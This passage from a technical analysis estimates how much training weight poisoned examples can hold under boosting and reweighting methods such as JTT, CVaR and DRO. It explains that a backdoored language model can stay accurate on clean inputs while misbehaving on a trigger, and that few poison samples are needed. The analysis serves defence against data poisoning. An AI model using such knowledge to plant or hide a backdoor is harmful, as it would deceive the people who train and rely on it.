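Third, boosting theory measures error on fresh clean points, and a backdoor need not raise that error at all. A classifier could meet even a full guarantee like SmoothBoost's by being accurate on ordinary inputs, yet still be wrong whenever the trigger appears. A backdoor may also need very little weight. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that the number of planted samples an attacker needs hardly grows with the training set, so the poisoned fraction can be tiny. If 250 documents in 100 million are poisoned and no document weighs more than ten times its equal share, the poisoned documents hold at most 0.0025% of the weight. They cannot dominate training by weight, but the model may still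 be unsafe.

### Calculating the largest possible share

The largest share of the weight that poisoned examples could hold is the assumed poisoned fraction times the cap, with the cap expressed as a multiple of the equal share. If this product is above 100%, the cap gives no protection. The table lists the product for 1% poison. The calculation for Just Train Twice assumes that the method flags 11% of the examples and gives each one 50 times the weight of an unflagged example.

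| Method | Cap, as a multiple of the equal share | Largest share for 1% poison |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | 1% |
| Trimming, 90% kept | 1.1 | 1.1% |
| Just Train Twice | 7.8 | 7.8% |
| CVaR, α = 10% | 10 | 10% |
| DORO on CVaR, ε = 1%, α = 10% | 10.1 | 10.1% |
| χ²-DRO, α = 30% | no fixed cap | 24% |
| CVaR, α = 1% | 100 | 100% |

A program that records the actual weights can often give a tighter limit on the weight that poisoned examples could hold, by sorting the weights from largest to smallest and adding up the top fraction η. If five examples in a sample of 1,000 each weigh ten times their equal share and the rest of the weight is spread evenly, ten poisoned examples could hold at most 5.5% of the weight, although the cap alone allows 10%. The weights change during training, so the program has to repeat the sum at each step and keep the largest result. If a language model's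 weights apply to tokens, the poisoned fraction must also be a fraction of tokens, since a few long documents can contain much of the text.

The same calculation can set the cap. If 1% of the examples are poisoned, guaranteeing that they hold at most 5% of the total weight requires capping each example at five times its equal share. For CVaR, this means an α of at least 20%.
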